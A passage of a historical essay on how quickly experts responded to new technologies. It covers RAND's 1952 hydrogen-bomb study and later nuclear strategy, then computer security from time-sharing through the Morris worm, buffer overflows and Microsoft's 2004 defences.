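| Hard | 8,000 feet | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The hydrogen bomb gave the Air Force a large advantage when aim was poor and the target was hard, but little when aim was good and the target was soft. Hitch and Capron thought that in the first case one hydrogen bomb could replace about eighteen 150-kiloton bombs, which was probably too low. They wrote that about eighteen of the smaller bombs would destroy a hard target "with certainty", but they seem to have divided 1 by the probability that a single bomb would succeed, which gives only the average number needed. If each bomb succeeds or fails independently, eighteen would leave the target standing more than a third of the time.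 A planner who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of destroying it would need more than 50, or two 25-megaton hydrogen bombs.

To estimate deaths, Hitch and Capron then divided each large city into rings around its centre and assigned a death rate to each. For a 5-megaton bomb, they assumed that 95 per cent of people would die within 2.5 miles, 80 per cent from 2.5 to 4 miles, and 25 per cent from 4 to 6 miles. For 25 megatons, they raised the last two rates to 95 and 80 per cent and added a ring out to 8 miles, where half would die. In a hypothetical city with 300,000 people in the inner circle and 200,000 in each of the next two rings, the smaller bomb would kill 495,000 people and the larger one 635,000. Five times the energy would therefore kill only about 28 per cent more people.

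By this method, fifty 25-megaton bombs would kill about 34 million Americans or 25 million Soviet citizens. Fifty of the smaller hydrogen bombs would kill nearly 23 million Americans, a higher toll than 250 large fission bombs would cause. These were upper limits, because Hitch and Capron assumed perfect aim, no warning and no shelters. Even if half the bombs landed more than 6,200 feet from their targets, though, American deaths would fall by only 5 per cent with the larger bomb and 10 per cent with the smaller. Ordinary blast shelters would cut deaths from the smaller bomb by a third, but from the larger one by less than a tenth.

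Bombing factories instead of cities would have made less difference than the war plans implied. Hitch and Capron drew up a short list of 72 Soviet plants in five industries, including steel and petroleum, and found that fewer than 60 of the largest bombs would destroy them. The same bombs would kill about 15 million people, because most of the plants were in or near cities. With a target list as long as those in recent war plans, almost every Soviet city would be destroyed and at least 30 or 40 million people would die.

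RAND concluded that the hydrogen bomb would help the Soviet Union more than the United States. American bombers could probably already cripple Soviet industry with fission bombs, so for the United States the new weapon was mainly insurance. The Soviets had fewer bombs, no nearby bases and no experience of long-range bombing, and they would have to cripple a larger economy. Hydrogen bombs would make these disadvantages matter much less. The United States had won its past wars by mobilising after they began. Fifty hydrogen bombs, even with targets chosen and bombs aimed with little skill, would at the least stop it from mobilising its industry for years, and at worst would leave it unable to carry on a war at all.

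Hitch and Capron wrote of defence that "We have no answer," meaning no complete answer. They thought a strong air defence was affordable even at ten billion dollars a year, but a few bombers would get through, and a few would be enough. Moving cities and factories apart would take everything the country could spare until 1960, and an attacker could choose different targets. Stocks of finished weapons would let the forces fight on without factories but would not save the people in the cities.

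The remaining option was deterrence. RAND advised the government to keep a bomber force that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate with hydrogen bombs, so that Soviet leaders would have no reason to attack. Hitch and Capron called the protection of SAC the "absolute priority" and noted that its aircraft and supplies were dangerously concentrated. They expected the Soviet threat in about five years and thought that any substantial defence would take at least five years to build. The Soviets exploded their first usable megaton weapon sooner than expected, in November 1955.

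The team also saw that deterrence might fail. Large-scale bombing of cities by both sides would amount to national suicide, so in a war the main problem would be keeping control of events. RAND suggested that keeping control might require limits on the means of fighting and on what each side tried to win. The classified report contained this central idea of limited-war theory five years before the best-known books on the subject.

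### What the fast study missed

R-237 lists blast, heat and gamma rays as the destructive effects of nuclear weapons. The list omits fallout, as does the memorandum by Hitch and Capron. Fallout forms when a bomb explodes close enough to the ground for the rising cloud to draw up soil. Radioactive remains of the bomb stick to the soil, and the wind carries it away until it settles. Censors cut some passages from R-237 but left the list of effects, and the advice on shelters and evacuation does not account for radioactive dust.

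RAND may have assumed that a bomb exploding in the air would leave little fallout. It placed the burst of a 25-megaton bomb at 5,000 to 8,000 feet. But *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War* (Brodie, 1957) gives the width of the Mike test's fireball as about three and a half miles, a radius of more than 9,000 feet. The government put Mike's yield at over five megatons, so the fireball of a 25-megaton bomb at RAND's chosen height would almost certainly have touched the ground.

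The public learned about fallout from a later test, Bravo, in which the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Brodie reports that dangerous and even lethal dust came down over thousands of square miles, as far as 200 miles or more downwind. It fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The General Advisory Committee (1954) discussed releasing information about fallout that November, and the AEC published its account in February 1955.

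Fallout undermined some of RAND's advice. People who had left a city in time might still be in the path of the dust, and a shelter that withstood the blast would also have to keep the dust out, perhaps for weeks. In another memorandum, RAND had considered dropping three 25-megaton bombs on a Soviet army group along the Rhine, where they would kill or injure up to 100,000 soldiers. Fallout would also endanger West German civilians and the troops the bombs were meant to protect.

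Warnings were available. The AEC's advisers had worried about radioactivity in 1949. On 10 June 1952, a month before R-237, specialists met at Los Alamos to plan the evacuation for the Mike test. The *Report of Evacuation Plans Conference* lists radiological conditions on the agenda. Air Force researchers had also tried to measure the soil that fell beyond the craters after two small tests in Nevada. A few strategists working quickly on secret data could easily overlook what specialists elsewhere knew, and very few outsiders could read the draft and point out what was missing.

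In September 1952 Major N. M. Lulejian, an Air Force officer, wrote *Effect of Superweapons Upon the Climate of the World*, a secret study of whether hydrogen bombs could change the climate. Volcanic dust had dimmed the sun after several large eruptions, and Lulejian (1952) calculated that bombs of 10 to 100 megatons, exploded at or below ground level, might cut sunlight by 10 to 20 per cent. Explosions every six months might cool the whole Northern Hemisphere, including the country that set them off.

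Lulejian calculated that very fine dust blocks sunlight about 330,000 times as well as it blocks heat leaving the Earth, and concluded that it could dim the sun as much as coarser volcanic dust with 330,000 times fewer particles. This does not follow, because the ratio compares two kinds of radiation, not two sizes of dust. Lulejian knew the numbers were unreliable and asked other experts to check them and to sample the cloud from the Mike test.

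In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the best-known study of what they called nuclear winter. They gave more weight to smoke than to soil, concluding that fires in bombed cities could send up enough soot to darken and chill much of the hemisphere. Scientists have since argued about how severe the cold would be. RAND had predicted extensive firestorms in 1952, but considered only the danger to the people beneath them. RAND was therefore quick to study only the dangers it listed, and researchers took three decades to examine one of the largest possible effects of those fires.

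### Secrecy and the army manual

RAND could respond quickly because Los Alamos shared secrets with it, but secrecy also kept RAND's conclusions from almost everyone else. Physicists had begun to withhold nuclear results in the 1930s at Szilard's urging, and after the war Congress required secrecy by law. American Heritage describes the guard in RAND's lobby, the doors that opened only to people with a special pass, and the top-secret section of its library.

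Army officers took much longer to plan for the older atomic bomb. George Reinhardt taught the use of new weapons at two army schools between 1949 and 1954 and then joined RAND. His short history, based mostly on his own experience, starts with the bombing of Japan in August 1945. The army issued its first manual on using atomic bombs against troops in November 1951, more than six years later.

Secrecy was one of several causes. Reinhardt (1964), in *Nuclear Weapons and Limited Warfare*, recalls that the first bombs were scarce, expensive and so heavy that only large bombers could carry them. The Air Force had those bombers and saw no reason to study battlefield use, while the Army and Navy had no way to deliver the bombs. Officers also believed that the bomb would decide any war by destroying cities. When the Army's staff college took up the question in 1949, the general in charge of atomic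 weapons projects told Reinhardt to show him, if he could, how to use the bomb in battle, and added, "It is not a tactical weapon."

By then secrecy was holding the work back. In early 1950 Reinhardt had to get special permission to read a top-secret manuscript on the effects of atomic weapons. About six months later the government published almost the same text for anyone to buy. The army classified its 1951 manual as confidential, even though a reader could work out much more sensitive figures from the public book. Military journals began to discuss atomic tactics openly in 1952, but the service schools could not use unclassified reference data until the spring of 1954.

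The Bravo test took place that spring. The army had just begun to teach ordinary officers about bombs of the 1945 kind when weapons hundreds of times as powerful made much of the lesson obsolete. Reinhardt writes that by the end of the Korean War tactics lagged further behind technology than they had in the late 1940s. He had co-written one of the first books on atomic tactics and clearly resented how little attention the subject received, but his dates support the complaint. The army took six to nine years to absorb the atomic bomb, and the hydrogen bomb arrived after seven.

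### The public argument over strategy

Strategists had usually had much longer to adjust to new weapons. Brodie points out that nobody recorded the first military use of gunpowder, in the fourteenth century, and that modern firearms came about five hundred years later. Armies could change their methods gradually, because each new gun did the same job as an older weapon. Atomic bombs ended this gradual adjustment, and hydrogen bombs threatened the remaining links with past strategy, such as the careful choice of industrial targets. Brodie made this last argument publicly in 1957, after Hitch and Capron had made it in secret in 1952.

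The government released little information to outsiders and waited almost a year and a half to publish the main results of the Mike test. Brodie's article on the military meaning of thermonuclear weapons had already appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1954.

That same month Secretary of State John Foster Dulles gave the speech that became known for "massive retaliation". He wanted to deter aggression, including attacks on distant allies, by threatening to respond with America's great striking power at places of its own choosing. This was expected to cost less than keeping large armies everywhere. Critics replied that the threat would soon be hard to believe, because once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, a president who carried it out over a small war would risk losing New York. Reinhardt thinks the doctrine might have been ideal for Korea in 1950 but was foreseeably out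 of date by 1954. RAND had described the underlying problem in July 1952, but only for readers with a security clearance.

If total war was suicidal and the threat of it not always believable, the United States needed a way to fight limited wars. Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* and Robert Osgood's *Limited War*, both published in 1957, made this case to a wide audience. Kissinger and Osgood wanted governments to restrict their aims as well as their weapons. Kissinger thought that a limited war could include small nuclear weapons, and strategists disagreed about this for years.

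The military research organisations were working on the same problem. RAND's Sierra Project, a series of studies of limited wars, gradually won acceptance in the Air Force from 1956. Its early war games were set in the Middle East and Asia, where the players could more easily assume that neither side would escalate to total war. Some of the results were discouraging, and Reinhardt records a bitter joke among the players that in such wars "it is much easier to annihilate our friends than our enemies." Field commanders sometimes waited days for permission to use nuclear weapons, and by then the enemy had reached towns full of friendly civilians. When both sides used the weapons, the likely result was a stalemate that ruined the country the United States had come to save.

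In the open literature, strategists reoriented toward the hydrogen bomb between Brodie's article of January 1954 and the books of 1957. An earlier date is defensible within RAND, since R-237 mentioned further research already in progress, but one project does not show that the hydrogen bomb had become a main subject for the whole community. Reinhardt says that the administration's attention moved from limited war to missiles after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957.

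### Protecting the force that would strike back

After Sputnik, American officials tried to match Soviet rockets with their own. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, thought they had misunderstood the problem, because a large force does not deter an enemy who can destroy it on the ground in a surprise attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) distinguished the ability to strike first from the ability to strike back after an attack. Only the ability to strike back reliably deters a surprise attack, and most writers had assumed that any country with hydrogen bombs would have it.

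Wohlstetter set out six requirements for a retaliatory force. It had to be affordable and safe in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. If a bomber had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the last five, it would have only about a one in three chance of meeting all five.

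The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the ten bombers stood far apart in very strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack on that scale. He also estimated that spreading bombers out would cost the defender ten dollars for each dollar the attacker spent. A squadron cost about half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that might destroy it cost about 16 million, and the estimate allowed for missiles that failed or missed. In 1956 an average of about 4 per cent of SAC's bombers were in the air, including aircraft without bombs, although many people believed that a third were always airborne and ready to fight.

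The worry was already familiar inside the government. RAND had asked for a protected bomber force in 1952. According to Wohlstetter, the Air Force had decided in the early 1950s to bring many bombers home from exposed foreign bases and use those bases mainly for refuelling. The argument reached the public about six years later, partly because the facts behind it were secret. Wohlstetter gave the example of P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel prize-winning British physicist who had analysed military operations during the war. In a 1956 book, Blackett judged it fairly safe to assume that no secret invention would upset his conclusions. A few pages later he doubted a report that engineers could fit a hydrogen bomb into a long-range missile, but the report was true and invalidated his calculation.

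Wohlstetter may have made the nuclear balance sound more delicate than it was. His argument depended on what the Soviets might soon be able to do, and by late 1961 American intelligence had found that they had only a few long-range missiles. Even if he was wrong about the near future, the distinction between striking first and striking second would still hold, and because a nuclear force takes years to build, planners must allow for enemies who cannot yet attack it.

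Supporters of "minimum deterrence" thought deterrence was easier. They said that the ability to kill perhaps ten million people would be enough, and that a few missiles could ensure it, especially if they kept moving. Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen, in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), replied that the Soviet Union had lost more than twice as many people in the Second World War and recovered, and that in a crisis its leaders might prefer losing ten million people to suffering an American first strike that could kill 150 million. Wohlstetter and Rowen therefore wanted larger and better protected forces, along with non-nuclear forces for small wars. They also expected the Air Force to keep the main role. Since the Air Force paid for most of RAND's work, that part of their advice deserves some suspicion.

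Protecting weapons by spreading them over many bases created another danger, because more people could set one off by accident or without permission. Wohlstetter and Rowen suggested coded locks that would keep a crew from using its weapon until a responsible commander sent the combination. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. Weapons engineers and members of Congress had also pressed for them, so the strategists deserve only part of the credit.

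By then many strategists were writing about arms control. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) treated it as cooperation between enemies who both wanted to avoid a war. If each side feared a surprise attack, each had a reason to strike first in a crisis, and both would be safer if neither could destroy the other's weapons on the ground. The first Polaris submarine had gone on patrol in November 1960, carrying missiles that were hard to find and therefore hard to attack. Polaris met RAND's 1952 demand for a force that could survive an attack, though with submarines instead of bombers. Wohlstetter had warned that the submarines might have trouble receiving orders.

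### How much the strategists led

*Rethinking the Bomb* disputes the familiar account in which civilian thinkers at RAND and the universities explained the new weapons to everyone else, changed American policy and perhaps prevented a third world war. It calls this account "at best, overstated and misleading" and cites the historian Bruce Kuklick, who says that the strategists "groped in the dark" and that their ideas had little effect on events. David Alan Rosenberg, another historian, argues that nuclear strategy consists of decisions about war plans, budgets and forces. Those decisions often bore little resemblance to the published theories.

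The dates partly support the sceptics. Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb almost two years before RAND received the data, so RAND's advice to build it quickly cannot have started the programme. Dulles announced massive retaliation eighteen months after RAND had told the Pentagon that total victory might become obsolete. *Rethinking the Bomb* adds that the United States kept seeking superior nuclear forces for decades, although the leading academic theory implied that a modest, well-protected force would be enough. This does not count against every strategist, since Wohlstetter and Rowen had argued that a modest force would not be enough.

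RAND's case is stronger on the safety of the bombers. Its analysts identified the weakness early, briefed the people who could correct it, and kept returning to it. The Air Force did move many bombers home, as RAND had advised, but this does not prove that the advice caused the decision.

The historians question the strategists' influence more than their speed, since the date of RAND's study is the same whether or not the government followed its advice. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, later told Rosenberg that nuclear strategy depended on the president's views and intentions, which few strategists were in a position to know. He said that neither planning documents nor even the forces themselves determined it.

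## Computer security and the spread of computer networks, 1967 to 2004

Computer security began with the problem of sharing one machine. In the early 1960s engineers found ways for many people to use a large computer at once, each at a separate terminal, and by 1967 American government offices were buying such systems in growing numbers. In the armed forces, the people at the terminals did not all have permission to see the same secrets. For most of the next twenty years, the field's leading researchers tried to build a computer that would show each user only the secrets that person was allowed to see, while other engineers were connecting computers to one another.

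Two events in the table therefore have two dates, the earlier for shared computers and the later for networks.

| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Spring 1967; October 1972 | Speakers at a conference warn about shared computers; an Air Force panel warns about networks |
| First joint act | October 1967; November 1988 | The Defense Department forms a task force on shared computers; researchers meet after the first big attack on the Internet, and a response centre follows |
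| Demonstration | 1969 | The Defense Department sets up ARPANET, an experimental network of computers at different sites |
| Reorientation | 1989 to the late 1990s | Attacks across networks become a main subject of research |
| Protection in general use | Mid-1990s; August 2004 | Companies sell firewalls; Microsoft releases a version of Windows with a firewall switched on and defences against a common flaw built in |

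### One computer and many clearances

Before time-sharing, users handed in punched cards, operators ran the programs one after another, and users came back later for the results. With time-sharing, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), many users' programs and data sat in main memory together, and users worked out of the operators' sight. Universities worried mostly that one program would accidentally overwrite another. At Edinburgh, users of the shared system still logged in with four-letter passwords in the late 1980s and never had to change them.

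The armed forces also had to stop one user from reading another's data. In spring 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told computer scientists at a conference to assume that users' programs were hostile. He thought a properly designed operating system, the software that controls a computer and divides it among users, would probably cost no more than 10 per cent extra.

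Later that year a contractor proposed selling time on a computer that it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department realised that it had no policy on this. In October it formed a task force under Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had opened the session at which Peters spoke. The task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Defense Science Board, 1970), concluded that existing technology could protect secrets if every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on a protected line, but not if some users had no clearance and worked at unguarded terminals. The task force added that the computer industry would eventually have to supply machines with proper safeguards. Officials classified the report as confidential, though they admitted that a good technical library held the same information.

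Little happened for two years. Roger Schell, an Air Force major who thought Ware's group had listed problems without solving them, then commissioned another study. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that every known team that had tried to break into an existing system had succeeded. Most of the designers' customers were commercial, and the designers thought deliberate attacks on such customers were unrealistic, so they had guarded only against accidents. The study's panel estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not mix secrets of different classification levels on one machine, and proposed an $8 million programme to build a system that could.

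The panel wanted designers to put all the security functions into a small "security kernel", because repairing holes as people found them would not work. A team that found no more holes might just lack the imagination to find the rest. Other programs would have to go through the kernel to reach any file, so mistakes elsewhere in the operating system could not expose secrets. An early demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions, and researchers hoped to prove mathematically that such a small program worked.

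### The Bell–LaPadula rules

Proving that a system is secure requires an exact definition of "secure". David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed one between 1972 and 1976 at the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation working for the Air Force. They gave each file a level of secrecy and each user a clearance, which also applied to any program the user ran. Their first rule, "no read up", was already familiar from paper documents. It allowed a program to read only files at or below its own clearance.

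That rule alone is not enough. Suppose a captain with a secret clearance uses a text editor that a spy wrote. The editor runs with the captain's clearance, so it is allowed to open a secret list of targets. If it copies the list into an unclassified file, the spy can read it there without any clearance, and nobody has broken the rule. Daniel Edwards, an NSA member of Anderson's panel, called this kind of program a Trojan horse.

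Bell and LaPadula's second rule, "no write down", blocks it. A program that is reading one file may write only to files at the same level or above. With the secret list open, the captain's editor has these permissions:

| Level of the other file | May read it | May write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Top secret | No | Yes |
| Secret | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential | Yes | No |
| Unclassified | Yes | No |

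The editor may add to a top-secret file that it cannot read, because this moves information only upwards. It might fill the file with rubbish, but that would not reveal a secret. Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system that starts out secure stays secure as long as every change obeys the rules. An evaluator could therefore check each kind of change instead of trying to imagine every possible attack.

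Real systems needed exceptions to these rules. The program that runs a shared printer has to read top-secret documents and also write unclassified ones to their own queue, which the second rule forbids. Designers had to exempt it and show separately that it was trustworthy. Secrets could also leak through the resources that programs shared. For example, most systems stop anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. A Trojan horse with top-secret access could open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. A spy's program could then read the signal by repeatedly trying to change the file and noting each refusal. Designers could slow down these "covert channels" but not eliminate them all.

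Some specialists also doubted the definition. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described a system that answered any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest security level. McLean claimed that it satisfied Bell and LaPadula's theorem, though it obviously protected nothing. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model.

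### The Orange Book and its few customers

Stephen Walker, a Defense Department official, wanted manufacturers to build secure systems as ordinary products and a government centre to grade them. The centre opened within the NSA in the early 1980s. It circulated a final draft of its criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and issued them in 1985. There were four divisions:

- D: little or no protection.
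- C: users can control access to their own files and the system keeps records, but people with different clearances should not share it.
- B: the system labels files by level and enforces rules like Bell and LaPadula's.
- A: the system does the same, and its makers have used approved proof software to show that the design fits the security model.

Even the top grade, A1, required a proof only of the design, because proving the finished program took too long. On one project, trained specialists verified two to six lines a day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly 7 to 20 years to verify the kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, which had about 10,000 lines and in 1985 became the first system to earn an A1 grade. Probably fewer than 200 people could do the work.

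Robert Boyer and J Moore, who wrote theorem-proving software, called verifying a design and then trusting the program a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought this was a sensible compromise, because work on the design exposed the worst mistakes soonest, and by the time anyone had proved a whole system correct, its manufacturer would be selling a version three or four releases newer.

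Very few customers bought the resulting systems. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of SCOMP, and its marketing staff thought an A1 grade would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with the grade below. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) conceived a secure system for its VAX computers in 1981, began full outside tests in late 1989 and then cancelled it. Steven Lipner, the responsible manager and a former member of Anderson's panel, made that decision because he expected the product to lose money. By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and costly, and export controls would have cut foreign sales. Government buyers often asked for strong security when they invited bids but later dropped the requirement.

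To finish sooner, DEC had also left out support for Ethernet, a common way to connect computers within a building. The company was about to offer a secure shared computer to customers who had mostly moved to individual workstations and wanted to connect them.

### Why the model did not fit open networks

In January 1983 ARPANET adopted TCP/IP, a common set of rules that let separate networks exchange messages, and the linked networks became known as the Internet. One database listed about 200 host computers on the network in 1982, about 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 in early 1989, according to a report by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO, 1989).

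A security kernel worked only if one owner granted the clearances and labeled the files, and one kernel checked every request. An open network like the Internet did not meet these conditions, because each site ran its own machines and nobody managed the whole. A request might come from a stranger with no clearance, using a computer whose software the recipient could not inspect. Even the builders of Blacker, a set of security devices for a military network, had trouble deciding which parts of a network counted as users and which as files. Blacker received an A1 grade in 1991 after a five-year evaluation. Orman (2003) writes in *The Morris Worm* that the Internet still had no formal model of secure operation.

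Evaluators sometimes avoided the problem by excluding networks from the evaluation. In 1996 Microsoft's Windows NT had a grade in the Orange Book's C division, but the grade applied only to a computer with no network connection and its floppy-disk drive disabled.

The Bell–LaPadula rules were also about secrecy. Banks worried more about unauthorised changes to their records and had no use for military clearances. A program could halt a computer without reading any secrets, and so without breaking either rule.

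Anderson's panel discussed the network problem in 1972, only three years after ARPANET began. Each connected computer would have to deal with users over whom its owner had little control, so the panel rejected managers' assumption that encrypting the lines between computers made them safe. It also described an identity problem that it called unsolved in general. When a user proves who she is to computer B, and B requests information from computer C on her behalf, C needs a way to check that the request comes from B and that B has identified the user correctly. The panel proposed spending about $1.9 million on network security over six years, less than a quarter of the sum it wanted for a secure shared computer.

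These warnings had little effect. The Air Force's computer security work lost its funding in 1976. Late that year the Defense Department chose contractors to build a secure network, Autodin II, with a kernel and formal proofs. The project fell years behind schedule, partly because of a court fight over what "formal specification" meant, and the department cancelled it in 1982. In 1983 the department moved its operational traffic from ARPANET to a separate network, Milnet. Officials had planned to control the few points where messages could cross between the two networks, but Orman reports that by 1988 there were no controls.

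### The worm of 2 November 1988

Robert Tappan Morris was a graduate student at Cornell, and his father was chief scientist of the NSA centre that graded computers by the Orange Book. On the evening of 2 November 1988 the younger Morris released a worm. It infected VAX computers and one type of Sun computer that ran versions of the Unix operating system from Berkeley. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, gives a detailed account, having fought the worm as a computer scientist at Purdue University. It had four ways in:

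- Mail: the mail program, sendmail, had a testing mode in which a sender could put commands where the recipient's address should go. Many sites had left this mode on.
- An overlong question: a program called fingerd answered questions about a site's users and set aside 512 bytes of memory for each question. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess made VAX computers run instructions hidden in the question.
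- Passwords: the worm tried users' names, a list of 432 words and then the computer's own dictionary. Any user could read the file of scrambled passwords, so the worm could test its guesses without setting off an alarm.
- Trust: users could list other computers from which they might log in without a password. The worm read these lists on each machine it captured and tried the machines they named.

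The last method worked because one computer accepted another's identification of a user without checking it, a problem that Anderson's panel had described sixteen years earlier.

Once inside, the worm sent a 99-line program, which fetched the rest of the worm from the machine that had launched the attack. The new copy hid its traces and looked for more targets. Morris had tried to limit the number of copies. Each one was supposed to check for others on the same machine, and if it found one, one of the two would eventually stop. But one copy in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely, so a machine infected 70 times would end up with about ten permanent copies. The copies used so much processing time that some machines crashed.

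Newspapers said that the worm had infected 6,000 computers. GAO traced this figure to an estimate that 10 per cent of the machines at MIT were infected, a rate that someone then applied to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked people at other sites put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have.

People improvised the repairs. Staff at Berkeley noticed the worm soon after 10 p.m. Eastern time and sent out a repair for sendmail just before 6 the next morning. That afternoon Purdue found that repaired machines were catching the worm again, because it was also getting in through fingerd. A researcher at Berkeley had worked out the fingerd attack soon after 8 a.m., but his colleagues did not read his message for more than twelve hours. A fault in the mail system kept Purdue's own explanation from leaving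 the campus. Berkeley sent repairs for both flaws that evening, but they arrived garbled, and many sites had no usable copy until the next day. Some sites had disconnected themselves for safety and could not receive the repairs.

On 8 November about 50 people met at the NSA's centre to review what had happened, and in their report they called for a central place to report problems and get solutions. The Defense Department's research agency soon funded one, the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. Dark Reading's *The Morris Worm Turns 30* dates its opening to early 1989. The community took its first joint step on open networks nineteen years after ARPANET began, but within days of the first large attack. Anderson's panel could arguably count as the first joint step instead, since it planned research on networks, but it dealt mainly with shared computers.

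Manufacturers were slower, and GAO heard that several had still not supplied repairs for sendmail and fingerd more than a month later. One company explained that it had to prepare about twelve versions of each repair for its different machines and check that none created a new security flaw. In later break-ins that year, intruders used a known flaw that remained at one site because the manufacturer had not supplied the repair, and at another because nobody had installed it.

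Few researchers had been working on such problems. Spafford writes in CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023) that the field in 1988 was mainly about cryptography, proofs that programs were correct, and covert channels. In an anniversary article in the trade paper Computerwoche, he recalls his advisers telling him there was "no future in applied computer security research". Until the late 1990s, many academics thought that security needed only careful habits, and he heard that this view came up when Purdue was considering him for tenure. Spafford had reason to remember the resistance, since he built his career on the practical work that others dismissed, but MacKenzie and Pottinger, who mostly followed the mathematical side of the field, describe much the same priorities.

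### Buffer overflows from 1972 to 2004

The fingerd flaw was a buffer overflow, in which input runs past the end of the memory set aside for it, called the buffer. The excess often overwrites the return address, which tells the computer where to find its next instructions when it finishes the current task. An attacker can replace the return address with the address of the input itself, and the computer then runs the input as a program.

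Anderson's panel described a similar attack in 1972. One operating system had a routine for copying data that did not check the addresses properly, so a user could overwrite part of the system and "seize control of the machine". Engineers already knew how to prevent such attacks. The Burroughs B5000, a computer of the early 1960s, marked its memory as either instructions or data and would not run data. Some compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, could check that each item fitted the space set aside for it.

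Unix was written in C, which had no such checks. C's standard library included a routine, gets, that read input of any length into a buffer regardless of the buffer's size, and fingerd used it. Spafford complains that the official C standard kept such routines after the worm, and says programmers created hundreds more overflow flaws over the next fifteen years.

In 1996 a writer using the name Aleph One published step-by-step instructions for the attack, which Bellovin calls a cookbook in *35 Years of Defending the Internet*. Two years later Crispin Cowan and colleagues presented StackGuard, a compiler that placed a known value next to the return address. Overlong input would normally change this value before reaching the address, and the program would detect the change and stop. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which used a similar check throughout the system.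 On processors that supported it, Windows also blocked data from being run as instructions, at first mainly in its own programs. Bellovin says that overflows once made up about half of all attacks and that technology has stopped most of them, though attackers have learned to use pieces of a program's own code instead.

Thirty-two years passed between the panel's description of the flaw and the Windows release. In *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack blames secrecy for the delay. He argues that if a clear explanation had appeared in 1985, most of the defences would have been in place when the Internet spread. Readers objected that specialists had published analyses of the worm years before 1996. They also pointed out that attacks rose sharply after Aleph One's article, so manufacturers may have been responding to the attacks rather than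 to the explanation. Secrecy can explain only part of the delay, because the Air Force had approved Anderson's study for public release. But the study covered the flaw only in a short passage, while Aleph One's readers could try the attack for themselves.

### Firewalls, encrypted connections and Microsoft

Orman writes that even before the worm, specialists had divided into those who hoped to fix all the flaws and those who wanted to keep a step away from the Internet. Keeping a distance was easier, because an organisation with thousands of flawed computers could not repair them all, but it could install a firewall, a computer that blocks unwanted traffic at the point where the organisation's network meets the Internet. Bellovin called the firewall a "network response to a host security problem". Researchers published the main designs in 1989 and 1990, and firewalls became a commercial product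 around 1994, when Bellovin and William Cheswick wrote a book about them.

The field began to change direction at this point, twenty years after ARPANET started. Universities took most of another decade to accept network security as a proper subject.

Firewalls gave less protection as people used the Internet for more purposes. They had to let email through, and the ILOVEYOU program of 2000 arrived by email. Laptops that employees took home were infected with the Code Red worm of 2001 and carried it back inside the firewall. In 2003 the Blaster worm disrupted a railway's signalling network. Bellovin rates the exposure of computers as moderately low from 1990 to 1995 and very high from 1996 to 2003, although far more organisations had firewalls in the second period.

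The web also brought shoppers onto the network, and they had to send credit card numbers across it. In 1995 the browser company Netscape introduced encrypted connections, which hide what passes between a browser and a website and let the browser check a certificate showing whose site it has reached. This solved a real problem, but Anderson's panel had already pointed out that encrypting a line does not protect the computers at either end. Bellovin adds that when thieves set up false banking sites, people did not notice that the right certificate was missing.

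In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features. The company was under pressure from customers. Gartner, a firm that advises businesses on technology, had warned companies to stop using Microsoft's web server, which Code Red had attacked. Bellovin also thinks that the end of the dot-com boom eased the pressure on software companies to release products quickly. Microsoft began to release security fixes on a fixed day each month, and its 2004 Windows update turned on a firewall by default, which gave owners some protection even if they didn't understand the danger.

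### Late researchers or unwilling buyers

Security researchers were arguably late. They spent the 1970s and 1980s working on how to secure shared military computers while the network grew. A student's worm then got into thousands of machines through flaws that had nothing to do with security clearances. No widely used tool stopped buffer overflows in ordinary C programs until a decade later.

Many of the people involved say they already knew their systems were insecure. Paul Vixie, who fought the worm at DEC, told Dark Reading, "We all kind of knew the equipment we had was not safe". Spafford said in the same article that the worm reinforced lessons people had already learned, and that organisations do not value security enough to pay for it. They also have no good way to measure security, so a manager cannot easily show what the money bought. Anderson had found in 1972 that manufacturers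 saw no commercial reason to defend against attack, and most of them did not have one for the next thirty years.

The poor sales of A1 systems are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because customers who turned down DEC's product were refusing an expensive shared computer without a standard network connection, and might still have paid for a secure workstation. The unrepaired flaws of 1988 are better evidence. Berkeley published working repairs within two days, but some manufacturers had still not passed them on a month later. Microsoft's delay also supports the claim. StackGuard showed in 1998 how to block the most common kind of overflow, but Microsoft took until 2004 to protect all of Windows, and did most of that work after its sales were threatened.

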